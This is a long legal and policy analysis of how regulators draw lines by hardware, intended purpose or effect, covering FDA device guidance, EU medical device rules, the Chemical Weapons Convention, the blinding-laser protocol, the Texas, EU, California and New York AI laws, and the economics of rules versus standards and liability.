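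Lasers for rejuvenating the skin fail the low-risk test because they can burn skin and eyes, and devices that stimulate the brain to improve memory fail it because of the risks of electrical stimulation. Anthropic's safeguards for equipment that acts on the human body likewise apply regardless of what its maker claims.

Software can sometimes avoid this line if another company makes the needle. FDA staff said that an app that gives wellness advice based on readings from a separate, authorised glucose monitor might qualify. This seems reasonable, because the FDA has already reviewed the part that pierces the skin. But the agency may never review the advice, which could also be wrong.

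### Software that advises doctors

Covington notes that the wellness guidance doesn't directly address AI, although the FDA presented it as part of its AI policy. The companion guidance on clinical decision support software, issued the same day, matters more for AI. It explains an exclusion that Congress created in 2016. Software that supports a medical decision is not a device if it meets four conditions:

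1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software.

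The rules have no separate category for AI. A language model that reads a doctor's notes and lists suitable drugs, with the guideline behind each, might meet all four conditions. The same model fails the first condition if it analyses a heart trace, even if its advice is identical, and fails the third if it advises patients directly.

The fourth condition is the hardest for AI to meet. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline, but nobody can check a neural network by reading its billions of numbers. The FDA therefore recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how its method works and how well it performed in testing. That may let a doctor judge whether the software is generally reliable, but it doesn't necessarily show why the software recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. In an emergency there may be no time to check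 anything, so the FDA generally treats software for urgent decisions as a device.

The FDA's main relaxation in January 2026 was for software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was usually a device, so developers had a reason to add worse options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the two documents are more flexible in places but not wholesale revisions. That seems right for decision support, where the statutory conditions haven't changed, but it understates the change for blood pressure.

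### The European Union regulates some products by name

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from a product's "intended purpose", which it takes from the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. These are all the manufacturer's own statements, so the definition gives less weight to the circumstances of sale than the American rule does.

BioSemi sold a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain and other organs, and said it was not for medical use. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that it still needed certification as a medical device. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling under the previous law that equipment for investigating the body's processes is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. As an example of equipment without a medical purpose, the court mentioned sports equipment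 that measures how organs are working, which would include a runner's heart-rate strap. On that reasoning, WHOOP would have had a better argument in Europe than it had in the United States in 2025.

Once software has a medical purpose, the EU classifies it largely by the harm a mistake could cause. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, the second lowest of four classes. It moves to class IIb if a decision based on that information could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU therefore combines a test of intent, the medical purpose, with a test of consequence, the possible harm. Developers complain that Rule 11 leaves very little software in class I, since almost any medical advice could harm somebody.

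For some products the EU does without a medical purpose altogether. Annex XVI of the regulation lists six groups:

- contact lenses and other items placed in or on the eye;
- products that surgeons insert to change the body's shape, except piercings;
- fillers for the skin;
- equipment for removing fat;
- lasers and other strong light sources for treating skin or removing hair and tattoos;
- brain stimulators that send currents or fields through the skull.

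A coloured contact lens can scratch or infect the eye just as badly as one that corrects vision, so it makes sense to regulate both. The list also makes the rules harder to avoid with a disclaimer. A company that sells a brain stimulator to video-game players can't escape them by saying the device treats nothing, and since 2022 the EU has put these stimulators in class III. But a risky new product stays outside the list until the European Commission adds it.

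The United States has at least one exception of the same kind. In 2005 Congress classified all contact lenses as medical devices, including those people wear only with a Halloween costume.

### "For research only"

The simplest way to get around an intent test is to print a false purpose on the label. "For research use only" is an honest label for the chemicals and unfinished test kits that laboratories buy and nobody should use on patients. But people who sell drugs can use the same label to avoid drug regulations.

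In *United States v. Dessart*, which the FDA describes in its 2021 rule, the defendant ran a website that sold steroids, human growth hormone and the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs, and described them as "for research only". The judge told jurors that they weren't bound by the seller's statements if other evidence conflicted with them, and the jury convicted on every count. Sellers continued to use this tactic after the case, and in December 2024 the FDA warned several online sellers of weight-loss drugs who used similar labels.

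Another seller, a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts marked "not for human consumption", although its owners knew that customers bought them as drugs. An importer described products containing prescription ingredients as tea and coffee. The maker of surgical gloves that were stored in a rodent-infested building denied that they were for medical procedures, but its only customer was the US government, which bought gloves only for medical use.

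Sellers can't avoid the rules by leaving the label off either. In a case about balloons of laughing gas sold in the car park of a rock concert, a federal court reasoned that buyers could learn everything they needed to know from the setting. The missing label might even strengthen the evidence of intent.

These cases were fairly easy because the products had strong effects and few plausible innocent buyers. Most people who wear a fitness band are interested in fitness, so officials can learn much less from the circumstances of sale. The same would be true of a motorised mount sold "for agricultural use only" in a farming district.

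### Why keep a test that sellers can game?

An intent test can cover a harmful product that isn't on any list. In *United States v. Johnson*, a man imported the active ingredient of some cough medicines and sold it for recreational use. Five of his customers died within four months. The substance was not on the government's list of controlled drugs, so prosecutors relied on its intended use as a drug. He received a 77-month sentence.

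The intent test also leaves room for medical judgement. Doctors often find new uses for a device before its manufacturer has the money or incentive to run a trial, particularly for rare diseases and children. A strict hardware rule could make each new use illegal until somebody paid for an application. But the intent test also allows some off-label uses that have poor evidence behind them, and it doesn't make them any safer.

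Companies object that the FDA uses their speech against them. Mintz's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry that Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* (2025) suggested that WHOOP might argue that the First Amendment protects truthful wellness claims. The FDA answers that it regulates the product and uses the speech only as evidence of its intended use, which courts have repeatedly allowed. The agency's 2021 rule quotes comparisons that a glass pipe is illegal drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for drugs, and that aviation officials don't regulate a car unless someone intends it to fly.

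Companies that make products with several uses had a more practical complaint. They told the FDA that treating a product's design as evidence of its purpose would discourage such products, because a useful feature might suggest a purpose the company didn't intend. The FDA replied that it had long considered design and that innovation hadn't suffered. It offered little evidence for this, and products that companies decided not to build would be hard to count.

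Companies can also find it hard to predict how the FDA will interpret a change of wording. The agency treated WHOOP's changes to its label and dial as compliance, but when an importer deleted references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog, the agency saw an attempt to hide the product's real use. The distinction is defensible, because the importer's product still had the same effect on the mind, while a wristband has plenty of ordinary uses. FDA staff recommend asking the agency before selling the product, which is probably less disruptive than spending eleven months under a warning letter.

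## How do treaties and AI laws define bans by purpose or by effect?

The FDA can infer a product's purpose from its label or sales pitch, but inspectors have no such evidence when a government secretly makes nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore combines purpose with facts that inspectors can check. Newer AI laws use other combinations. Texas bans certain systems only if somebody intended the harm, while the EU's AI Act bans some because of their effects. California and New York set thresholds in casualties and dollars to define which risks developers must manage, rather than to define bans.

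### Poisons with an innocent use

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That includes chlorine, many pesticides and many medicines. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

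The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes such as farming, industry and medicine; for protection against chemical weapons; for law enforcement; and for military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel. Countries copy these purposes into their criminal law but sometimes leave one out. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* omits the military uses, so an army there might have to argue that burning such a fuel is a peaceful purpose.

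Inspectors can use the size of a stockpile as evidence of intent, which they can't observe directly. A 10-hectare farm that applies two litres of a toxic pesticide per hectare once a year needs 20 litres. If inspectors find 5,000 litres, enough for 250 years, the farm's own needs don't explain the amount. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a cooperative that stores pesticide for its neighbours. But quantity is also a condition in its own right, so even a farmer with a sincere purpose could fail the test by holding far too much.

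Quantity is much less useful as evidence of purpose when the aim is assassination. The attackers who poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 needed only a perfume bottle of Novichok, a nerve agent. In that case the type of chemical is enough to show a prohibited purpose, because Novichok has no use in farming or plastics manufacturing.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely countries and inspectors must monitor a chemical, not whether it can be a weapon. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses, and a country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that plastics makers now use in very large amounts. A plant must declare its production if it makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year.

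WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains to student delegates that a chemical intended as a weapon counts as one even if it isn't on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Chlorine isn't on them because it has ordinary uses such as purifying drinking water, but in 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. A ban that only listed chemicals would not have covered that attack, or any use of Novichok agents before they were added to the schedules in 2020.

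Such a broad definition can also cover acts that hardly anyone would call chemical warfare. US federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, under the law that implements the treaty after she put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover. The victim burned a thumb and rinsed it with water. The law applied if read literally, because revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The Supreme Court still ruled for Bond in 2014, reasoning that Congress had not clearly meant to cover a local assault of this kind.

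### Pesticides and tear gas

The treaty defines toxic chemicals by their harm to people or animals, so its ban doesn't cover a weedkiller that harms only plants, though its preamble recognises that other international law prohibits herbicides as a method of warfare. Many herbicides and insecticides can poison people and so meet the definition, but they are legal to use in farming, which is a permitted purpose.

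If a soldier sprayed enemy troops with a poisonous herbicide from an ordinary weed sprayer, the herbicide would become a chemical weapon. The sprayer probably wouldn't, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers only devices and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical weapons. This gap matters little, since the herbicide alone is enough for a violation.

Whether tear gas is legal depends on who uses it and where. Police may use it to control a riot, but under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced by the University of Oslo, countries promise not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The usual justification is that troops under attack can't quickly tell tear gas from nerve gas and might retaliate with something worse. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a tear gas that police commonly use at riots.

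The exception for law enforcement is vaguer than it looks. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Freeing hostages is law enforcement, but the type and quantity of the gas were hard to reconcile with keeping the hostages alive. In 2021 the treaty's members answered this question about purpose by ruling out the use of a class of chemicals, deciding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement.

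### Lasers designed to blind

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a much narrower test. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or one of several. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of vision to below 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet roughly what most people see at 200.

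Evidence of what a weapon was designed to do can come from its manufacturer. In 1995 a Chinese company offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, and Human Rights Watch reported that its sales literature listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application. A seller who left out that statement would have been harder to accuse, but would still have had to explain the purpose of a laser that had no rangefinder and was too weak to burn metal.

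The protocol expressly allows blindness as a side effect of legitimate military lasers, including those that disable an enemy's optical equipment. Armies must take all feasible precautions against causing blindness, but a rangefinder that blinds a soldier isn't a banned weapon. A farm laser designed to burn weeds isn't one either, even if a soldier aims it at someone's eyes, because the protocol depends mostly on what the designer intended, perhaps years earlier. The chemical treaty depends on what the present owner intends, so it would cover a pesticide misused in the same way.

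States probably agreed to the ban only because it was so narrow. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and almost any strong laser can damage an eye. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have covered equipment that no major army was going to give up.

### What Texas must prove

Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or using AI for a short list of purposes. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit self-harm, harm another person or commit a crime. Other bans cover systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and social scoring by public bodies. Under the code, a disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group such as women or an ethnic minority, is not enough by itself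 to show intent to discriminate.

Some of the bans are narrower still because they require a "sole intent". One of these covers systems for making child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes. On a literal reading, it doesn't apply to a company that sells an image generator for both advertising and deepfakes, because the company has two intentions. Ordinary criminal law may still apply.

Suppose a chatbot has encouraged a dozen Texans to hurt themselves. The case would be a civil one, and only the state's attorney general could bring it under this law. It would go roughly as follows:

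1. Someone complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general may then demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, along with other documents reasonably necessary to investigate.
2. If the attorney general finds a violation, the company gets written notice and 60 days to cure it. A company that fixes the problem, documents the fix and changes its internal policies escapes the lawsuit.
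3. Otherwise the attorney general must show in court that the company developed or deployed the chatbot in a way that intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm. The court starts from a presumption that the company used reasonable care, which the state can rebut.
4. If the state wins, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't. A continuing violation costs up to $40,000 a day.

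The third step is the difficult one. Transcripts of the dozen conversations would prove what the chatbot did, but not what the company intended. An internal email about keeping distressed users online might not be enough either, because a company that wants users' attention and ignores the danger is reckless, but doesn't intend for them to harm themselves. The state would have a much better case if the company had trained the chatbot on messages urging suicide.

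The code also protects a defendant if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. This protection is fair to a developer whose customer misuses an ordinary chatbot. Read literally, though, it could also protect a developer who built a system for a prohibited use and sold it to people who used it as intended. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would make parts of the law almost useless.

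Ferraro and Saber (2025) observe in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that Texas's AI law bans only a few intentional harms but gives the state wider powers to investigate. Those powers may matter more to most companies than the bans, since a single complaint can lead to a demand for documents long before anyone has evidence of intent.

None of these bans clearly covers the rifle mount. The provision on violence addresses AI that encourages a person to harm someone, so it fits a chatbot that tells its owner to fire better than software that aims and fires the rifle itself. Murder and assault laws cover most of what these bans miss, but they generally apply only after someone has attacked or tried to.

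### Objective or effect in the European Union

A chatbot could break the EU's AI Act even if nobody intended harm. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidance does not require anyone to intend to deceive, as long as the system uses such techniques.

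A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the same alternatives, objective or effect, and the same condition about harm. A regulator could therefore win without written evidence of intent, but it would have to show that the system changed people's behaviour and that the change was harmful. Proving intent is often easier when a company's own records reveal it.

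The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists nine prohibited practices. Most of the others are defined by what the system does in a particular setting, such as recognising emotions at work or identifying faces in public for the police, and don't require proof of harm in each case. Breaking Article 5 can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the legal guide *Chapter II*.

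The newest prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets different tests for providers and users. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

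The provider's rule therefore applies even if nobody can prove a bad motive and no victim has come forward. It also leaves general image generators legal if their makers install adequate filters. Article 5 has no such rule for weapons. If similar wording applied to motorised mounts, a company could sell software capable of tracking people only if it included reasonable protection against use with a rifle.

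### When software becomes a safety component

Most machines with AI in them will meet the Act, if at all, through Article 6, which doesn't ban anything. It classifies some systems as high-risk, and the companies that provide them must then manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet other requirements. Software in a machine is high-risk if it satisfies two conditions. It must be a safety component, or itself a product that EU safety law covers, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. (Manufacturers can sometimes follow official standards instead of using the outside body, without changing the classification.)

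The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives two ways a component can qualify as a safety component, one "intent based" and the other "consequences and risk based". A camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell qualifies by intent, because its maker designed it to prevent injuries. Software that saves gas in a household boiler has no such purpose, but it qualifies by consequence if a fault could cause an explosion or a carbon monoxide leak. The evidence of intent is in the instructions and advertising, which the provider controls, while consequence is assessed from the system's design and the ways it might fail.

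Industry worried that these definitions covered too much. In July the European Union added that software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance is not a safety component. The next paragraph of the amended Article 6 brings back into the definition any software whose failure "would endanger health and safety". The exemption therefore covers a thermostat that can only make a room chilly, but hardly any software that aims something dangerous.

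The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses such as hiring. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by the timeline's last update in October 2026. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

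The provider's stated purpose still matters a great deal, as it does in EU medical device law. Under the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside that purpose, doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. But the provider of a high-risk system must plan for such misuse as well as for normal operation.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. A general-purpose system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the company's documents present the system as suitable for almost everything and don't consistently exclude those uses. AI companies' usage policies can therefore affect how European law classifies their products, but only if their sales teams follow them. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk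 takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission wrote this draft in May, before the July amendment.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the Act excludes AI that anyone, public or private, sells or uses "with or without modification" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does not cover police work. It depends on the system's purpose, not on who the customer is or how the system is designed, so if an army lends a system to a civilian fire brigade, the Act can apply to the new use.

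### The three machines under the AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines include an example close to the herbicide sprayer, an AI system that chooses which areas of farmland to spray with chemicals. Its purpose may be to save chemicals, but it may be a safety component because it could endanger people nearby if it fails to account for them. The Commission contrasts this with AI that optimises irrigation, where a mistake normally only makes the crop too wet or too dry.

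The sprayer would be high-risk only if it also met the condition about outside assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires outside assessment for a list of products such as certain saws and presses. Sprayers aren't on the list, but safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" are. Adding a neural network that shuts the nozzles when it detects a person could therefore make the software high-risk, even though the weed detector alone would not.

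It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as self-evolving. If it does, some builders may prefer a simple laser scanner or bumper switch, which may well be just as safe. Others might leave out the detector. That would be worse for anyone walking through the field, although general machinery law would still require the builder to address the danger in some way.

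Under the July amendment, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Software that aims a fire hose could qualify because it helps put out fires, even if it never injures anyone. The better reading is probably that the function must concern dangers from the product itself, because the definition refers to a safety function "for that product". The software might qualify even on that reading, since a misdirected jet can knock a firefighter off a ladder. But fire monitors aren't on the machinery list either, so the hose is probably not high-risk unless it has a learning-based safety function. The Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include software that aims fire hoses, though it does include software that dispatches firefighters.

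The rifle mount is the least regulated of the three under this Act. An army's version falls under the military exclusion. A private owner's version isn't among the prohibited practices, and EU machinery law excludes weapons, so the safety-component rule doesn't apply through that route. If police used a mount that identified people by their faces in public, the Act's tight restrictions on live facial recognition would apply. Otherwise Europe relies on firearms law, criminal law and export controls, so the Act's silence doesn't amount to permission.

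### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set numerical thresholds for harm. Both apply to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general AI models, and most duties fall on developers that also have large revenues. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

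The first version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set a different threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

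| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Casualties in one incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | The same |
| Property damage in one incident | More than $1 billion | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred |
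| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The reporting deadlines and penalties come from Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison. The thresholds define a risk that the law requires developers to plan for, but they don't prohibit any use of AI. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes plans that cover how a developer assesses and reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects a model from theft and responds to incidents. Developers must review these plans every year. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that the largest developers must also publish their frameworks and follow them.

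A company that finds its model could help someone kill 60 people therefore doesn't break either law just by releasing it. It breaks the law if it has no adequate plan, ignores the plan it published or conceals an incident. The company also writes much of the standard the state will judge it by. New York's legislature originally passed something closer to a ban, a June 2025 bill that prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law relies on disclosure and planning instead.

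The rifle mount would rarely come near these thresholds. One self-aiming rifle could conceivably kill more than 50 people, but most mounts will run small tracking programs, not frontier models. The thresholds are harder to apply to 10,000 sprayers run by one frontier model. If a faulty update made each sprayer injure one person in a different field, it isn't obvious whether that would count as one incident or 10,000.

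### Proving an effect before it happens

A rule that depends on effects needs some account of what caused them, and AI systems tend to have many owners and makers. For example, a weed-spraying robot might hit a jogger with concentrated herbicide after four separate mistakes. The company that trained the detector had few photographs of people running. The robot's manufacturer set the detection threshold too high, the farmer turned off a warning because it kept interrupting the work, and a contractor mixed the chemical at double strength. If any one of these mistakes had been avoided, the jogger might have been unhurt, so each of the four can truthfully say that the others could have prevented the injury.

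Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring less than sole causation. California's and New York's phrase "materially contribute" lets a developer's contribution count even if a criminal later misuses the model. For the EU's ban on manipulation, Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission expects a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm. Such a link is much easier to show than a certain one, but it may be too easy to show if a regulator applies the standard to every dissatisfied user of a popular chatbot, because some of them would have made the same bad decision anyway.

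Rare harms are difficult to measure at all. Suppose the sprayer has a probability *p* of injuring someone each time it opens a nozzle. If the doses are independent, the chance of *n* doses without an injury is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For small *p*, this falls to about 5 per cent when *n* is 3 divided by *p*. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million doses without an injury. At 5,000 doses a day, that takes 600 days. The field must also resemble the places where people will use the machine, because testing behind a locked fence provides little evidence about the risk to joggers. A new version of the detector arguably needs a new test.

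This method can't be used for an event that could kill more than 50 people, since no one would run the trial. Developers instead test models for abilities that might lead to such an event, like answering detailed questions about making a nerve agent. These tests can be informative, but they move the assessment back towards capability. The state laws also give no figure for likelihood. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", which leaves companies to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 deaths qualifies.

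Acting early also requires someone to look for the danger, and a company may prefer not to know what its own tests would reveal. A record that engineers had seen the detector miss joggers would be strong evidence that harm was reasonably likely. Texas's law protects defendants who discover a violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This makes testing less risky, but because the law punishes only intentional harm, a company that never tested already faced little risk of liability.

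## What mistakes does each kind of line make, and how is it gamed?

Every rule described so far stops some harmless uses and lets some harmful ones through. How much each mistake matters depends largely on how rare the harmful uses are. When they are very rare, nearly all the uses a rule stops can be harmless, even if the rule sounds accurate.

### Twenty misusers among 100,000 buyers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 100,000 customers for a spraying drone, and 20 of them will use it to hurt people. A hardware ban stops all 20, but also the 99,980 who only want to spray crops. An intent screen, in which sellers ask about the buyer's plans and look for warning signs, catches 18 of the misusers (90 per cent) and wrongly flags about 2,000 innocent buyers (2 per cent).

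The share of flags that are correct is:

*sp / (sp + f(1 − p))*

Here *p* is the share of buyers who are misusers (0.0002), *s* is the share of misusers the screen catches (0.9), and *f* is the share of innocent buyers it flags (0.02). The result is 0.0089, so about one flag in 112 is correct. An official who knows only that the screen catches 90 per cent of misusers could easily assume that a flagged farmer is probably a criminal.

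Even if the screen caught all 20 misusers, fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false flags from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent helps much more, raising the share of correct flags to about 8 per cent. The share also rises to about 8 per cent if there are 200 misusers instead of 20, so the same screen works better on orders from a war zone than on orders from farming districts.

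A total ban is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the value it destroys. This ban would prevent 20 misuses and 99,980 legitimate uses, so the harm from one misuse must be about 5,000 times the value of one legitimate use. If the drone is worth $1,000 more to each farmer than the next-best option, the threshold is about $5 million per misuse. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so by that measure the ban would be worthwhile if each misuse killed someone. If the drone is worth $10,000 more, the threshold rises to about $50 million, and each misuse would have to kill about four people.

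The ratio falls to about 500 if there are 200 misusers and rises to about 50,000 if there are two. It also doubles if half the misusers get around the ban, for example by fitting a tank to an ordinary drone.

| Rule | Misusers stopped | Innocent buyers refused | Pays if one misuse costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 20 | 99,980 | About 5,000 legitimate uses |
| Refuse everyone the screen flags | 18 | About 2,000 | About 111 legitimate uses |
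| Go from the screen to a total ban | 2 more | About 98,000 more | About 49,000 legitimate uses |
| Punish misuse afterwards | Those whom the penalty deters | None | Depends on deterrence and the cost of enforcement |

The third row matters most to a government that already screens buyers. Adding a ban would stop only two more misusers, so the case for a ban is about ten times weaker than in the first row.

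A seller can also question flagged buyers further instead of refusing the sale. If a $200 check reliably separated farmers from misusers, checking everyone flagged would cost about $404,000, or roughly $22,400 for each misuser caught, which is much less than the cost of almost any serious injury. But nobody knows how many farm-drone buyers will become misusers, and some who do will not yet have decided to misuse the drone when they buy it.

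### Rules fixed in advance and standards applied afterwards

The three tests also differ in when officials decide what the law requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of this choice, defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards. A ban on spray tanks above 20 litres is a rule, while a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" sprayers is a standard, because a court must later decide what was unreasonable.

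Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to study tanks before choosing a limit. Standards usually cost more to use, because each manufacturer has to predict what a court will think, and each court has to work it out. Suppose the study for a tank limit costs $2 million, while a dispute costs $20,000 under the standard and $1,000 under the rule. The rule then becomes cheaper after a little over 100 disputes. (These numbers are invented too.)

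People are also more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A farmer can read the capacity on a tank but may need a lawyer to know whether a sprayer is unreasonably dangerous.

Kaplow separates the problem of overinclusive or underinclusive laws, which lawyers often blame on rules, from the question of when a law's content is decided. Both rules and standards can be simple or detailed. The 20-litre limit is crude because it measures only one thing, and its drafters could have added droplet size, range and a dozen exemptions. The longer rule would fit the danger better, but it would take more work to write and be harder for a small manufacturer to understand.

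Hardware tests are mostly rules, and intent tests are mostly standards. Consequence tests can be either. "More than 50 people" is a rule about the size of a harm, while "significant harm" is a standard. One exception is the federal ban on drones with anything "readily capable" of killing, which is a hardware standard. A list of forbidden buyers is a rule, although it concerns people, not machines.

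By Kaplow's reasoning, a numerical limit suits farm drones, because the same question comes up thousands of times, and a standard suits a rare case like the robot dog with a flamethrower. This reasoning is less convincing when the harm is a death, since a court's careful judgement afterwards doesn't help the victim. People who want to get around a clear rule also know exactly where to stop.

### When the wrongdoer can't pay

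Lawsuits work like a standard that private people enforce. Shavell's 1984 comparison of lawsuits with safety regulation found existing practice broadly sensible, because ordinary accidents mostly lead to lawsuits while serious hazards to health and the environment are subject to regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows mathematically why lawsuits fail for some hazards. A person facing only the threat of a lawsuit chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, to minimise:

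*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *h* is the harm it would cause, *q* is the chance that the victim sues, and *y* is everything the person owns. The model assumes any suit succeeds. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because nobody can pay more than they have. The cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, so the person's incentives are right only if the victim is certain to sue and the person's assets cover the harm.

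Suppose a spraying contractor with $200,000 in assets could cause an accident that does $10 million in injuries, and victims would sue half the time. A $5,000 sensor would cut the chance of an accident from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000. That would reduce the expected harm by $10,000, so the sensor is worth buying. But it would reduce the contractor's expected payments by only $100, so a contractor who cares only about money won't buy it.

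Courts can correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the corrected amount as the harm divided by the chance of being held liable, or $20 million here. That would give a large company the right incentive but would have no effect on the contractor, who still has only $200,000 and is what economists call judgment-proof.

The 2008 survey lists several remedies, including criminal penalties, safety regulation, making somebody with control over the wrongdoer pay, and requiring a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) points out that people who can't pay for the harm they may cause will take up risky activities too often and carry them out too carelessly. An asset requirement would keep some of them out, but it would also exclude careful contractors who are poor. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive, provided the insurer can see whether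 the contractor takes care.

The manufacturer could also pay whatever the user can't. If each of the 20 misuses cost $10 million and the misusers could pay nothing, this would add $2,000 to the price of every drone. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) warns that such a rule can work badly when customers differ, because careful or wealthy buyers end up subsidising the rest. Holding only the user liable may then be better.

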